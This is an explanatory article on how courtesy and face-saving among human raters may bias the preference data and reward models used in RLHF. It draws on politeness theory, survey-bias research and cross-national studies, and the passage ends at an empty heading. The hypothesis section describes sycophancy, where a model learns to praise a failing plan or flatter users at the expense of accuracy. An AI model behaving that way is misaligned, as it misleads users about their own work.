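# How face-saving norms among human raters affect the preference data used to train AI models

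## Background: human ratings in AI training, and the idea of face

Companies train AI chatbots partly on people's opinions of the chatbots' answers. People rate a single answer or choose the better of two, and the company adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones they favoured. This method relies on people recording what they think. In ordinary life they often don't say what they think, especially when the opinion is unfavourable and voicing it would embarrass someone. Sociologists and linguists study this restraint through the concept of *face*, the standing a person claims in the eyes of others, which criticism can damage and courtesy can protect. Researchers have long asked whether societies differ in how carefully people guard face. A newer question is whether the habit affects the ratings used to train AI models, and then the models themselves. Most of the evidence on this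 covers only one step of the process.

### From a rater's click to a trained model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for comments on a business plan that will lose money. A *rater*, a person whom the developer pays or asks to judge answers, sees the request and two answers. Answer A explains why the plan will fail. Answer B praises the idea and mentions the costs in its last line. The rater chooses A. The developer then trains the model on a short record of the request, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. Collections of such records are called *preference data*. They don't include the rater's reasons, and often don't include how strong the preference was. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that people make these judgements under instructions, in a cultural setting and short of time, and may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

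Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard procedure. Developers start with a language model that can already follow requests. They collect preference data and use it to train a *reward model*, which is typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns a request and an answer into one number, the score. The scores have to account for the choices in the data, and the usual link between the two is the Bradley-Terry formula:

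P(A preferred to B) = s(r_A − r_B), where s(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and s is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula assumes that each answer has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect it with some noise. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, A has a 73% chance.

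Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each record, the procedure computes a penalty, −log s(r_chosen − r_rejected), and adjusts the model to reduce it. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater clicks A and 1.31 when the rater clicks B. A click on B pushes the two scores towards each other, more strongly than a click on A pushes them apart.

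The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores. Adding five points to every score leaves each probability unchanged, so the reward model ranks answers without any fixed mark for "acceptable". As Lambert points out, the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the one shown beside it. The formula also has no term for the rater, so it treats a choice made from conviction the same as one made out of courtesy. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) calls the Bradley-Terry model "correctly specified" only when the real probabilities of choice follow from differences in an underlying reward. That condition can fail when a rater has another motive for choosing an answer.

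In the last stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for changing it too much from its starting point. The whole procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

Side-by-side choice is the most common form of feedback, but developers also use others. Raters may score a single answer from 1 ("very poor") to 5 ("excellent"), label it safe or unsafe, or write a critique. Users of a finished product press thumbs up or thumbs down. Some forms record the strength of a preference as well as its direction. In its early work, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, used an eight-point scale that ran from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other, with no midpoint for ties. Developers can also turn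 scores for single answers into comparisons. Lambert describes datasets whose makers paired the highest-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one, and notes that developers commonly reduce graded preferences to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

Developers no longer rely on human ratings alone. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, and developers train on the result. For many other tasks, an AI judge compares answers or grades them against a written checklist. Price is a large part of the reason. In the September 2026 version of the book, Lambert puts the price of one human preference judgement at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars a request, and that of an AI judgement at under a cent. Machine-written examples have largely replaced human-written ones for teaching models to follow instructions, but the evidence for replacing human preference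 data is more mixed. Academic experiments find that AI judgements work about as well as human ones, yet the leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage, and some studies get the best results by sending hard cases to people and the rest to machines. People also still write the tests and supply the correct answers that developers use to evaluate models.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much human judgement goes into the newest systems. According to Lambert, no developer of an openly released model has published its full human preference data together with the methods used to collect it. Outsiders who want to know whether raters held back usually have neither the ratings nor the instructions the raters were given.

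Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has low noise and high bias. A habit of courtesy among raters would be an exception, because it would bias the human data. Random errors cancel out as more raters are added, but a bias that most raters share remains, and a larger pool only gives a more precise measurement of it. The judgements still left to people also tend to concern tone, helpfulness and harm, where no program can show that a kind rating was wrong.

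### Face and the price of criticism

In *Interaction Ritual*, the sociologist Goffman (1967) defined face as "the positive social value a person effectively claims for himself" through the part others think he is playing in an encounter. Others can withdraw face, so it belongs more to the encounter than to the person. In Goffman's account, people defend their own face and, by a rule of considerateness, the face of everyone else present. The resulting working agreement rests on "temporary lip service to judgments with which the participants do not really agree". He observes in a footnote that street salesmen know a reluctant customer may buy simply to spare the seller a humiliation. Another footnote quotes a British civil servant's view that nobody need consider a junior clerk's feelings, while those of the head of a department are a principal element in the situation.

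Goffman's theory of face includes "mediated" contact, so working through a screen does not by itself exclude a rater from it. He also observed that people who expect never to meet again are freer to ignore the consequences for face, and an anonymous rater's position is closer to theirs.

In *Universals in language usage* (1978), the linguists Brown and Levinson turned these observations into a model of polite speech, which they reissued with a new introduction as the book *Politeness* (1987). The model divides face into *positive face*, the wish that others appreciate and approve of one's self-image, and *negative face*, the wish to act freely, without imposition. A *face-threatening act* puts one or the other at risk. *Examining Gender and Power on Wikipedia Through Face and Politeness* (Soubki, Choi and Rambow, 2024) draws a scheme from the theory in which a request threatens the hearer's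 negative face, because it obliges the hearer to respond, and criticism threatens the hearer's positive face.

Speakers, on this account, weigh the threat and choose their words to match. Brown and Levinson wrote the weight of an act *x* as a sum:

W_x = D(S,H) + P(H,S) + R_x

The weight of an act is the sum of D, the social distance between speaker and hearer; P, the hearer's power over the speaker; and R, how serious an imposition the act is considered in their culture. The heavier the act, the more the speaker softens it by hedging, hinting or, in the extreme case, saying nothing. *Keeping Up Appearances* (Dutt, Joshi and Rosé, 2020) gives the example that refusing a superior's order weighs more than asking a friend for some change. The three terms have no agreed units, so the sum is better for ordering cases than for measuring them.

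Some of the theory's predictions show up in data. Soubki and colleagues applied automatic classifiers to about 1.3 million sentences in which Wikipedia editors discuss their articles. Administrators, who can block other editors and delete pages, wrote polite messages about 5% less often than editors without those powers, which is consistent with the power term (P). The difference is small, and the study covers how people talk to one another rather than how they fill in forms.

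Culture enters through the R term. Havaldar, Pressimone and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Styles across Languages*, had native speakers rate the politeness of 22,800 snippets of Wikipedia discussion in English, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese, and trained a model on the ratings. A request to stop editing as soon as possible came out as impolite in Chinese, but its direct English translation did not. A bilingual speaker they consulted agreed that the Chinese version sounds more aggressive, because Chinese norms do not usually allow such blunt instructions to a stranger.

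A rater who scores an answer from 1 to 5 can soften a criticism only by raising the score, whereas someone criticising a colleague's draft can apologise and still state the criticism in full.

It is less clear whether a low mark threatens anyone's face. Dutt and colleagues labelled 296 typed conversations in which one anonymous online worker tried to persuade another to give to charity. They counted doubts about an organisation the other person was representing as an attack on that person's positive face. By the same logic, a low mark for a chatbot's answer could threaten the face of the people who built it. But they also stress that rights and obligations alter the threat. For example, a teacher who sets homework does not offend the pupils, even if they dislike it, because that is a teacher's job. Finding fault is a rater's job, so for some raters criticism may carry almost no threat.

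### Is the theory Western?

Brown and Levinson claimed to have found principles common to all peoples, based on evidence from English, Tamil and Tzeltal, a Mayan language of Mexico. Lim reports in *Politeness in the 1990s* that most of the dissent in the following decade was about this claim, and that critics also thought the theory focused too much on the hearer's face.

This sense of "face" came into English from China, and Chinese has two words for it. The anthropologist Hsien Chin Hu explained the difference in a 1944 article that Goffman cites. *Lian* is the respect a group has for a person's moral character, which someone who cheats loses. *Mianzi* is the prestige that comes with success, office or connections, and people can have more or less of it. A product's maker loses mianzi when the product gets a poor mark, while a rater whose employer catches them clicking at random could lose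 lian. *On the Concept of Face* adds that nobody is obliged to gain face, but losing it is serious, and people can lose it through the conduct of those close to them as well as their own. This fits badly with a theory based on two wishes of a separate individual.

Pérez Hernández (1999), in *Grounding Politeness*, lists Yoshiko Matsumoto and Yueguo Gu among the scholars who rejected the split between positive and negative face, and concludes that Brown and Levinson's theory fits mainly Western, individualistic societies. Matsumoto argued that a Japanese speaker cares less about defending a private territory than about acknowledging each person's place in the group. Gu argued that a Chinese host who presses an invitation on a guest is being polite, whereas Brown and Levinson's theory treats this as restricting the guest's freedom. Gu also argued that politeness in China is a norm people must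 live up to as well as a means of avoiding offence.

The dispute matters for ratings because the reason people soften criticism affects what would make them stop. If they do it to spare a particular person, the softening should fade once no such person is in view. If they do it because moderation is considered proper for someone in their position, it could persist under anonymity, and even when the author is a machine. Changing how the employer describes the job might then reduce it more effectively.

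### How a "poor" answer gets marked "good"

Raters may give generous ratings for several reasons, and survey researchers have names for most of them. A *response style* is a habit of using a rating scale in a certain way regardless of the question's content. *Acquiescence* is the habit of agreeing or choosing the positive side. People with a *midpoint* style tend to choose the middle of the scale, and those with an *extreme* style tend to choose its ends. *Courtesy bias* means giving the answer that the respondent thinks will please the person or organisation asking. *Social desirability bias* is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good.

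Suppose one of these tendencies influences a rater who privately thinks an answer is poor, a 2 on a five-point scale.

| Tendency | What the rater records | What should change the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | "Good", if the form asks whether the answer is good | Asking whether the answer is poor: the rater now agrees with that |
| Midpoint style | "Okay" | A scale with no middle |
| Extreme style | "Very poor" | A plain yes-or-no question |
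| Courtesy bias | "Good", to please whoever asks | A questioner with no stake in the product |
| Social desirability | "Good", to seem fair or generous | Full anonymity |

Only courtesy bias and social desirability bias concern face directly. Courtesy bias protects someone else's face, while social desirability bias protects the rater's own. Acquiescence may come from politeness, but tiredness and haste also produce it. Midpoint and extreme response styles would not turn "poor" into "good", but a group of raters who favour the middle of the scale will look lenient towards bad answers and harsh towards excellent ones.

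All five tendencies affect *scale use*, the step from a private judgement to a point on the scale. A rater who thinks an answer is good because it meets local standards has a different *standard of judgement* and hasn't softened anything, but the recorded mark is the same. In the data of Havaldar and colleagues, the average Japanese snippet scored close to "slightly polite", while the averages for the other three languages were nearest to neutral. Japanese editors may write more politely, Japanese readers may count more things as polite, or Japanese raters may avoid the rude end of the scale. The averages alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

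Statisticians call the missing condition *measurement invariance*, which means that the same private judgement produces the same recorded answer in every group. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that RLHF assumes something like this without testing it. They cite decades of survey research showing that people often answer without holding any opinion, either to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. They also point out that a word such as "helpful" means "informative" to one rater and "emotionally supportive" to another. When they removed the least consistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. But a rater who is courteous every time is consistent, and would pass the same filter. Ghafouri and colleagues also limit their claim, because they expect most raters to have a real preference and report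 it when one answer is plainly better.

### The hypothesis, claim by claim

The suspicion that face-saving distorts AI models is a chain of separate claims, and evidence for one of them says little about the next.

1. **Raters soften criticism.** They record a better mark than their private judgement would give, or leave out a fault they noticed. Considerateness of this kind is well described in conversation. Rating for pay is another setting, with finding fault as part of the job.

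2. **They do so towards a machine.** A chatbot has no standing to lose in Goffman's sense. Either raters treat it as if it had, or they are protecting a person: the developer, the employer or themselves.

3. **Groups of raters differ in it.** National surveys do find differences in how readily people agree and how they use scales. The other claims could hold without this one, in which case models would inherit a softness common to raters everywhere and the nationality of the workforce would make no difference.

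4. **The form of the data preserves it.** If a rater lifts every mark by one point, the lift disappears as soon as the developer turns the marks into comparisons. It survives in a score that training uses as it stands, or when the rater lifts some answers more than others.

5. **Training passes it on.** Here the chain needs more than leniency. A rater who is too kind to bad answers of every sort leaves the model poorly corrected, but gives it no reason to become kind itself. For a model to learn *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy, the raters' courtesy has to favour one type of answer over another, so that answer B, with its praise for the failing business plan, wins comparisons it should have lost.

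## Whose feelings or standing a rater might protect when judging a machine

A chatbot has no face to lose, but a lenient rating could still protect the company that built the model and wants the rater's opinion, or the user who wrote the request. It could also protect the rater, who has a reputation to maintain, at least with whoever pays for the work.

The evidence is very uneven. Experimenters have tested politeness towards machines since the 1990s, but they have mostly failed to reproduce the large effect they first found. Survey researchers have better evidence that people adjust their answers to suit whoever is asking and to protect their own image, though they gathered most of it before chatbots were widely used. There is hardly any direct evidence that raters are courteous towards the user in the prompt, although this kind of courtesy would probably shape a trained model most.

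### The model itself

People who call a lesson dull when a friend asks will often call it fine when the teacher asks. Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University wondered whether people would be just as polite to a computer that asked about its own performance. After a first report in 1994, Nass, Moon and Carney published the work at length as *Are People Polite to Computers?* (1999). *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment and describes the original procedure.

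Thirty students each used a desktop computer that showed them 20 facts about American culture, supposedly chosen to suit what they already knew, and then gave them a 12-question test. The computer told every student that eight answers were right and repeatedly praised its own teaching, which made it obvious what a polite evaluation would be. The students then rated the computer on 21 adjectives, such as "competent", "fair" and "warm". Ten answered on the same computer, ten on an identical one in another room and ten on paper. The same-computer group averaged 5.6 on the combined index, and the other-computer group averaged 4.5. Answers in the same-computer group were also more alike, which the experimenters took as a sign of white lies. A second experiment found the same pattern, and the participants insisted that they had not been polite to a machine.

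Nass and his co-author Reeves thought the response was automatic. Human brains developed in a world where only living things behaved socially, so they expected a machine that teaches or praises to trigger the manners people use with each other, regardless of people's beliefs about machines or experience with them. Participants in the study had little reason to be polite, since they used computers every day and the program called itself "this computer", never "I".

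Heyselaar ran the same procedure in 2022 with 132 participants at a Dutch university and found no effect. Both groups averaged 5.7. With that many people, an effect as large as the original would have been hard to miss, although a difference of up to about a third of a standard deviation is still possible. Heyselaar's explanation is that few people in the early 1990s had encountered a computer that did anything social, and that the politeness faded as such machines became ordinary.

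Heyselaar also raises the possibility that participants in both rooms were polite, because people now assume that devices share data and those in the next room may have expected their answers to reach the first computer anyway. The averages are consistent with this, since both groups in 2022 scored close to the original study's polite group and well above its frank one. But they would also look like this if Dutch students in 2022 liked the program better than Stanford students had.

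Experiments with other machines have mostly produced weak effects or none. In *Media Equation Revisited*, 63 people talked for ten minutes with Max, a life-sized animated character, and then evaluated it. They were kinder when Max asked the questions than when they filled in a paper form in front of it. But they differed only on competence, one of four scales, and people who filled in the form in another room, where frankness should have been easiest, were not significantly harsher. FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to replicate the 1999 paper, Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020), and records it as failed. In that experiment, 107 students chatted briefly with a humanoid robot and rated it aloud to the same robot, a different robot or a tablet. On a five-point likeability scale, they gave it 3.05, 2.78 and 3.09 respectively.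 If students had been tactful toward robots, the ratings given to the tablet should have been the lowest, but they were not.

Carolus and colleagues ran a smartphone study with 108 people. It made no difference whether the phone being judged or another laboratory phone asked the questions. But participants who answered on their own phones were noticeably harsher than those who answered on the phone they were judging. People may be franker on a familiar private device, even if the machine they are judging has no face to protect.

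None of these machines could converse like a current chatbot. Nass suggested that people are polite to machines in response to cues such as using language, paying attention to the user and doing work that people used to do. A chatbot supplies all three. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* expects people to respond socially to chatbots despite Heyselaar's result, because chatbots are still new and send richer social signals than a desktop computer. Heyselaar expects that in the long run people will not. Both are predictions rather than findings. The novelty should wear off soonest for paid raters, who may read model answers all day.

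It is hard to find a published experiment that repeats the 1999 design with a current chatbot, in which the chatbot asks one group about itself and someone else asks the other group. The nearest recent evidence comes from *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), in which an AI interviewer questioned people who had just used a chatbot. The interviewer asked them for a rating, and the researchers also generated ratings automatically from their interview answers. The ratings people gave directly were clearly more lenient, with many perfect 5s, while the generated ones included a significant share of 1s and 2s. Courtesy could explain the gap, but so could an interview that drew out complaints the users considered minor, followed by an automatic grader that counted every complaint as serious.

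*Observe, Ask, Intervene* (2025) hints that people may be more honest with a machine. It tested a virtual co-host that asks people how a meeting is going. Participants said they had answered it honestly, and one expected to be more honest with it than with a person "because it's an inanimate being". However, they were reporting their own honesty, and they were judging the meeting rather than the co-host. The case that raters soften marks to spare the model is weak. The best-powered test of the original procedure found no effect, and the strongest result in favour came from groups of ten.

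### The company that asks

A rater may be thinking of the developer's employees, who could be disappointed by a poor rating. Emily Jones gave the original account of courtesy bias in *The Courtesy Bias in South-East Asian Surveys* (1963). Jones was writing about face-to-face interviews in which the interviewer, often a stranger, wrote down the answers. Survey researchers usually respond to this bias by hiding the sponsor's name and wording questions so that an unfavourable answer sounds acceptable. Jones's account comes from survey practice, which can't by itself show how much of a favourable answer was courtesy and how much was real satisfaction.

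The market-research magazine Quirk's published a report on customer surveys that put identical questions to people in person, by telephone, on paper and by computer. Answers became kinder and less frank as human presence increased, even on paper forms when other people were nearby. Customers at their own computers were the most candid, and were more willing to mention problems that the researchers already knew existed. This suggests that some of the customers who praised the service to an interviewer had noticed the same faults and kept quiet.

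The belief that a person is listening also changes behaviour. In Aharoni and Fridlund (2006), participants deferred more to an interviewer when it was presented as human rather than as a computer, and they tried harder to engage or appease it. Tourangeau (2001) discusses, with reference to Nass's experiments, whether a friendly survey interface could have the same effect by itself. Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger tested this in two web studies and a telephone study, each with more than 1,000 people. Pictures, voices and similar features had only one significant effect on how far people tried to look good, and it was very small.

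A rater alone with a web form is therefore in the situation where people tend to be frankest, but may still think of the people behind the machine. Leichtmann and Nitsch asked their participants whether they had been thinking of anyone while they judged the robot. On a five-point scale, the average was 2.54 for the programmer and 3.30 for the human behind the machine, with wide variation in both. So some participants did think of the robot's makers, although this made no visible difference to their ratings.

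Courtesy towards a developer could also make paid raters too strict. A company that hires people to find faults presumably wants them found, and a polite rater who believes this will be severe and might even invent faults. Ordinary users asked "How did we do?" after a chat are more likely to think that praise is welcome, so the same courtesy could make them too lenient.

### The user in the prompt

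Suppose a user pastes in their first short story and asks whether it is ready to send to publishers. One answer is that the story needs rewriting, with reasons. The other is some praise and a suggestion to polish the story a little. A rater who imagines the writer reading the first answer may choose the second, even after reading the story and agreeing with the first.

A rater who protects the user's feelings may sincerely think the gentler answer is better, because they count those feelings as part of what makes an answer good. A rater who is lenient towards the model or its maker is instead softening a verdict. In the terms of the previous section, concern for the user changes the rater's standard of judgement rather than their use of the scale. It also favours gentler answers, so a model could learn flattery from it. Sparing the model's feelings gives no reason to prefer either answer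 if the same model wrote both.

There is little evidence for this beyond the reasoning above. People spare each other's feelings in conversation, but a rater is only watching the exchange and will probably never meet the user, so the rater's sympathy could be quite weak. A direct test would show raters the same two answers with different descriptions of the user. One group would read that a beginner had written the story and was waiting for the reply, and the other that the request was an invented example. If the second group chose the more candid answer more often, raters in the first group had been protecting the user. If the choices didn't change, raters may prefer gentle writing for its own sake, or may have thought the gentle answer was right.

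### The rater's own standing

Raters may also want to protect their own standing by not admitting that they can't follow an answer about tax law or protein folding. There is strong evidence that people dislike admitting ignorance. In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs*, Bishop and colleagues (1980) asked residents of the Cincinnati area about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third offered an opinion. Most of those opinions disappeared when interviewers first gave people an easy way to say that they hadn't thought about the matter.

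A rating form with no "cannot judge" button puts a rater in much the same position, but it may not make them lenient. Someone who can't tell which of two proofs is correct will choose based on other signs of quality, such as length, confidence or tidy formatting. On a single-answer form, they might choose "good" because it seems the safest answer when they don't understand the material. In both cases, the data includes a judgement that the rater didn't actually make.

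The wish not to seem harsh is harder to identify, because few studies separate it from courtesy towards the asker. Social desirability bias in general is well documented, and it shrinks when no interviewer is involved. Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008), in *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, asked university graduates about embarrassing matters such as failed courses and checked the replies against university records. Graduates admitted more, and reported more accurately, on the web than to a telephone interviewer. Those questions concerned the respondents' own past, though, and a rater who gives a chatbot a low mark admits much less about themselves, if anything.

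Full anonymity would probably reduce face-saving, since raters with no reputation at stake have no reason to be tactful, but it would also give them less reason to read carefully. In *Complete Anonymity Compromises the Accuracy of Self-Reports* (2012), Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues found that anonymous respondents sometimes admitted to more unflattering things, but also answered less accurately and with less effort.

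### Fear of losing the work

A rater who never gives low marks may be afraid of not getting paid rather than concerned about anyone's feelings. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, whoever posts a task can reject the finished work and pay nothing for it. Each rejection lowers the worker's approval rate, and many other tasks are open only to workers whose rate is high. Workers can also lose access to a platform altogether. In March 2024, the news site Rest of World reported that Remotasks, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, had cut off its workers in Kenya that month.

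Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, examined how such conditions affect judgement. They studied three platforms operating in Venezuela and an outsourcing firm in Argentina, read 210 sets of instructions and interviewed 55 workers, managers and clients. They concluded that insecure work and dependence on the income led workers to obey the instructions, which reflected the client's view of the world. Interfaces and performance scores further limited the workers' room for judgement.

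Obedience can look like politeness in the data, but an obedient rater's marks depend on what the employer checks. Some employers mix in questions to which they already have an answer, and others compare each rater with the majority. Under either method, a frightened rater tries to guess the expected mark, so fear can make the rater generous or strict. A tired rater may also give a high mark to save time when the form requires a written reason for every low one. Raters who are saving face should be generous whatever the checks reward, whereas frightened raters should become strict if the checks start to reward strictness.

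If raters in a poorer country give milder marks than raters in a richer one, the reason may be a culture that prizes courtesy or greater dependence on the job. The two groups' positions are not equal just because their employer pays both at the local rate and can dismiss either without notice.

### How to tell the explanations apart

The explanations differ in what should remove the leniency. An experimenter could hide raters' identities, guarantee their payment regardless of the marks they give, or conceal the source of the answers. The predictions below are inferences from the motives described above, not findings.

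| What the rater protects | If the rater is anonymous | If pay is secure | If the answer's author is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Little change | No change | Leniency fades |
| The company | Leniency weakens, but some goodwill may remain | No change | Leniency fades if the rater can't tell whose product it is |
| The user | No change | No change | No change |
| The rater's own image | Leniency weakens | Little change | Little change |
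| The rater's income | Leniency fades only if nobody can trace or reject the work | Leniency fades | Little change |

Guaranteed pay is the clearest test of fear, because it should barely affect courtesy. Employers could run this test cheaply by promising a random half of their raters full pay for a week, whatever ratings they give. Courtesy to the user is the only motive in the table that none of the three changes affects. To detect it, an experimenter has to change what raters know about the user.

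The effects of anonymity are hard to interpret. Platform workers often appear to clients only as an identification number, which hides their names but leaves their approval rate and next payment at risk. They have no face to lose with the client in the ordinary sense, yet they still have good reason to be careful. True anonymity brings in the carelessness that Lelkes and colleagues found, and careless marks can look like kind ones. Someone who clicks at random on a five-point scale will average 3, which is too high for an answer that deserves a 1 and too low for one that deserves a 5. An experiment therefore needs both good and bad answers to distinguish courtesy from carelessness, because courtesy should raise the marks of bad answers without lowering those of good ones.

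### A live conversation and a pair of anonymous texts

How polite raters are likely to be depends largely on the kind of rating a developer collects. At one extreme, someone who has just spent twenty minutes on a job application with a friendly chatbot is asked to rate it out of five stars. The company's name is at the top of the screen, and the score is for this assistant alone. If people are ever polite to a model or its maker, they are most likely to be polite in this situation.

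Personality seems to affect how people score conversations with machines. *Understanding how people rate their conversations* found that more agreeable users, meaning more cooperative and considerate ones, were more likely to rate their own conversation with an automated agent highly. These users may be softening their scores, but they may also enjoy the conversation more or behave in ways that make it go better. The link between temperament and scores isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

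Ratings from people who took no part in a conversation can provide a check on ratings from those who did. In *Substance over Style* (2025), users rated coaching chatbots they had just talked to, and three experts rated the 155 transcripts on the same questions. The two groups' agreement was low to moderate. This suggests that participants and later readers often judge a conversation differently, but it doesn't show which group was kinder. To find out, an experimenter would have to compare the groups' average ratings of conversations with known faults. Even then, a difference might reflect something the users knew and the experts didn't, such as whether the advice had helped.

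At the other extreme, a rater reads a stranger's request and two unsigned answers and has to choose one. The rater has no relationship with either author. Often the same model wrote both answers, so either choice gives the model and its company one win and one loss, and courtesy towards them can't favor one answer. Rejecting an answer doesn't look harsh either, because the form requires it. The rater still fears rejection, wants to look competent and cares about the user, and can now act on that concern for the user if one answer is gentler than the other.

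In Anthropic's early data collection, raters held the conversation themselves and chose between two replies at each turn. Comparing replies removes most of the reason to be polite to the model, but here the rater is also the user. If raters ask for an opinion on something they wrote and get one blunt reply and one flattering one, choosing the flattering one protects their own face rather than anyone else's. They would enjoy the compliment even if they were anonymous and their pay was secure.

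## What cross-national surveys show about agreement and criticism

Developers recruit raters in many countries, so if people in some of those countries are slower to criticise, the ratings depend partly on where the developer hired. For decades, survey researchers have compared how people in different countries answer questions, mostly by studying acquiescence, the habit of agreeing. Acquiescence is easier to measure than tact and only loosely related to it. Still, the results rule out a simple division between polite Asian respondents and blunt Western ones.

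### Separating agreement from opinion

Suppose a survey about a chatbot asks people to rate two statements, "It explains things clearly" and "I can rely on its facts", from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Ana likes the chatbot and answers 4 to both. Ben thinks little of it but tends to agree with survey statements, so he also answers 4 to both. More statements praising the chatbot wouldn't help tell them apart, because liking the chatbot and tending to agree both raise the scores. Adding two statements that criticize the chatbot would help.

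| Statement | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| It explains things clearly | 4 | 4 |
| I can rely on its facts | 4 | 4 |
| It is often confusing | 2 | 4 |
| It often gets facts wrong | 2 | 4 |

Ben has now agreed that the chatbot is both clear and confusing, and both reliable and unreliable. One measure of acquiescence simply counts such contradictions, which gives two for Ben and none for Ana. Van Dijk, Datema and colleagues (2009), in *Acquiescence and Extremity in Cross-National Surveys*, use a formula that also takes account of disagreement:

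A = ½ × [(P_agree − P_disagree) / P_total + (N_agree − N_disagree) / N_total]

P stands for the positively worded statements and N for the negatively worded ones. The index runs from −1, for someone who disagrees with everything, to 1, for someone who agrees with everything. Ana scores 1 on the positive half and −1 on the negative half, so her index is 0, while Ben's is 1.

Researchers can also use the negative statements to correct the opinion score, by counting disagreement with them as praise. Ana's average opinion is then 4 and Ben's is 3. Researchers can learn little from Ben's 3 about what he thinks of the chatbot, because his agreement with the negative statements cancels out his agreement with the positive ones. The count of contradictions is also imperfect, since someone who finds the chatbot clear about recipes and confusing about tax could sincerely agree both that it is clear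 and that it is confusing.

Many large surveys contain no pairs of opposed statements, so researchers average people's answers over many unrelated statements, reasoning that no single opinion would make someone agree with all of them. This works only if the topics are unrelated. In *An Examination of Acquiescent Response Styles in Cross-Cultural Research*, Fischer, Fontaine and colleagues (2009) looked at a measure that averages people's ratings of more than fifty personal values. In countries with high averages, employees also tended to feel more social pressure to stay with their employer. Fischer and colleagues suspect that the average partly reflects how strongly motivated people are, not only how they use the scale.

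### Asia has no common pattern

In *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?*, Anne-Wil Harzing summarises a mail survey of 26 countries that she published in 2006. Respondents in China and Hong Kong agreed about as often as average, seldom disagreed, avoided both ends of the scale and often chose the middle. This is roughly what one would expect from people who dislike saying no. Respondents in Malaysia and India showed the reverse on nearly all of these measures, and those in Taiwan fell in between.

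Respondents in Japan agreed least and disagreed most of all 26 countries, which makes Japan the worst fit for the idea of a polite, agreeable Asia. They also chose the middle option most often, so they may have expressed caution that way rather than by agreeing.

Answers also differed by ethnic group within Malaysia, where Chinese respondents generally fell between Malay respondents and those in China and Hong Kong. In Europe, people in the north and west agreed less than those in the south, with France in between. Russians and Poles disagreed readily, while Bulgarians and Lithuanians did not. Most Latin American countries resembled southern Europe.

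A later study, *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles* (Smith, Vignoles and colleagues, 2016), surveyed 7,122 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 nations. It used a six-point agreement scale and nearly equal numbers of positive and reversed statements, so a person with no tendency to agree or disagree would average about 3.5. The two British groups averaged 3.43 and 3.46, the two Japanese groups 3.50 and 3.52, the Thai group 3.51, the two Chinese groups 3.75 and 3.78, and the Malaysian group 3.93. Japan no longer has the lowest agreement in these data, but it is much closer to Britain than to China or Malaysia.

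### How stable the differences are

If national differences in agreement reflect a lasting habit, they should reappear in surveys on other topics. *Acquiescent Response Bias as an Aspect of Cultural Communication Style* (Smith, 2004) compared seven earlier surveys, each covering at least 34 nations. Six of them put the nations in broadly similar order, with correlations of about 0.5 to 0.7 (1 means perfect correspondence and 0 means none). The overlap is substantial for surveys with different questions and samples. However, none of the seven contained reversed statements, so shared opinions may have contributed to the overlap.

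The seventh survey, which did not fit the pattern, asked people to describe how others in their society behave. This exception matters for AI ratings because raters also judge something other than themselves. National habits that appear when people describe their own values may be weaker or different when they rate a stranger's answer to a question about spreadsheets.

Fischer and colleagues found much less stability. They combined published results on subjects such as anxiety, self-esteem, commitment to an employer and the fairness of managers, and added several existing measures of acquiescence. The average correlation between countries' scores on any two measures was only 0.096. This was reliably above zero, but so small that a country's score on one measure barely predicts its score on another. Fischer and colleagues allow that errors in the published averages may have hidden some of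 the effect, and warn that surveys devoted to one topic may exaggerate it.

Acquiescence varies by topic. In data from 16 countries, Van Dijk and colleagues found an average acquiescence index of 0.20 for questions about social inequality and 0.07 for questions about the role of government. They had expected countries to differ most on matters of personal importance, but the results only partly supported this. Countries hardly differed on social inequality, which people considered personally relevant.

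Researchers disagree about why national averages vary. Many use Geert Hofstede's scores for features of each country's culture. *Collectivism* is the degree to which people belong to close-knit groups and depend on them. *Power distance* is the degree to which a society is unequal and its less powerful members accept this. *Uncertainty avoidance* is discomfort with ambiguity. Harzing found more agreement in countries that scored high on all three. Johnson, Kulesa, Cho and Shavitt (2005), in *The Relation between Culture and Response Styles*, also found more agreement in collectivist countries, but less where power distance or uncertainty avoidance was high.

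The conflicting results on power distance are a problem for a theory based on face. In Brown and Levinson's formula, criticism threatens face more when the listener has more power, so people who take hierarchy seriously should be more careful about disagreeing. Harzing's result fits this prediction, but Johnson and colleagues' result contradicts it, and neither study settles the question. Johnson and colleagues had data on acquiescence from only ten nations, few enough that one or two unusual countries can reverse a result. But they counted how often people agreed with both of two opposed statements, which separates a habit of agreeing from actual opinion, and they accounted for differences between individuals.

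The link between agreement and collectivism has held up better. In a study of managers in 38 nations, Smith and Fischer (2008) found that agreement was highest among people in collectivist cultures who saw themselves as closely bound to others. But collectivism includes loyalty, conformity and modesty, so the link doesn't show that courtesy is the reason people agree.

### Harmony as a cause

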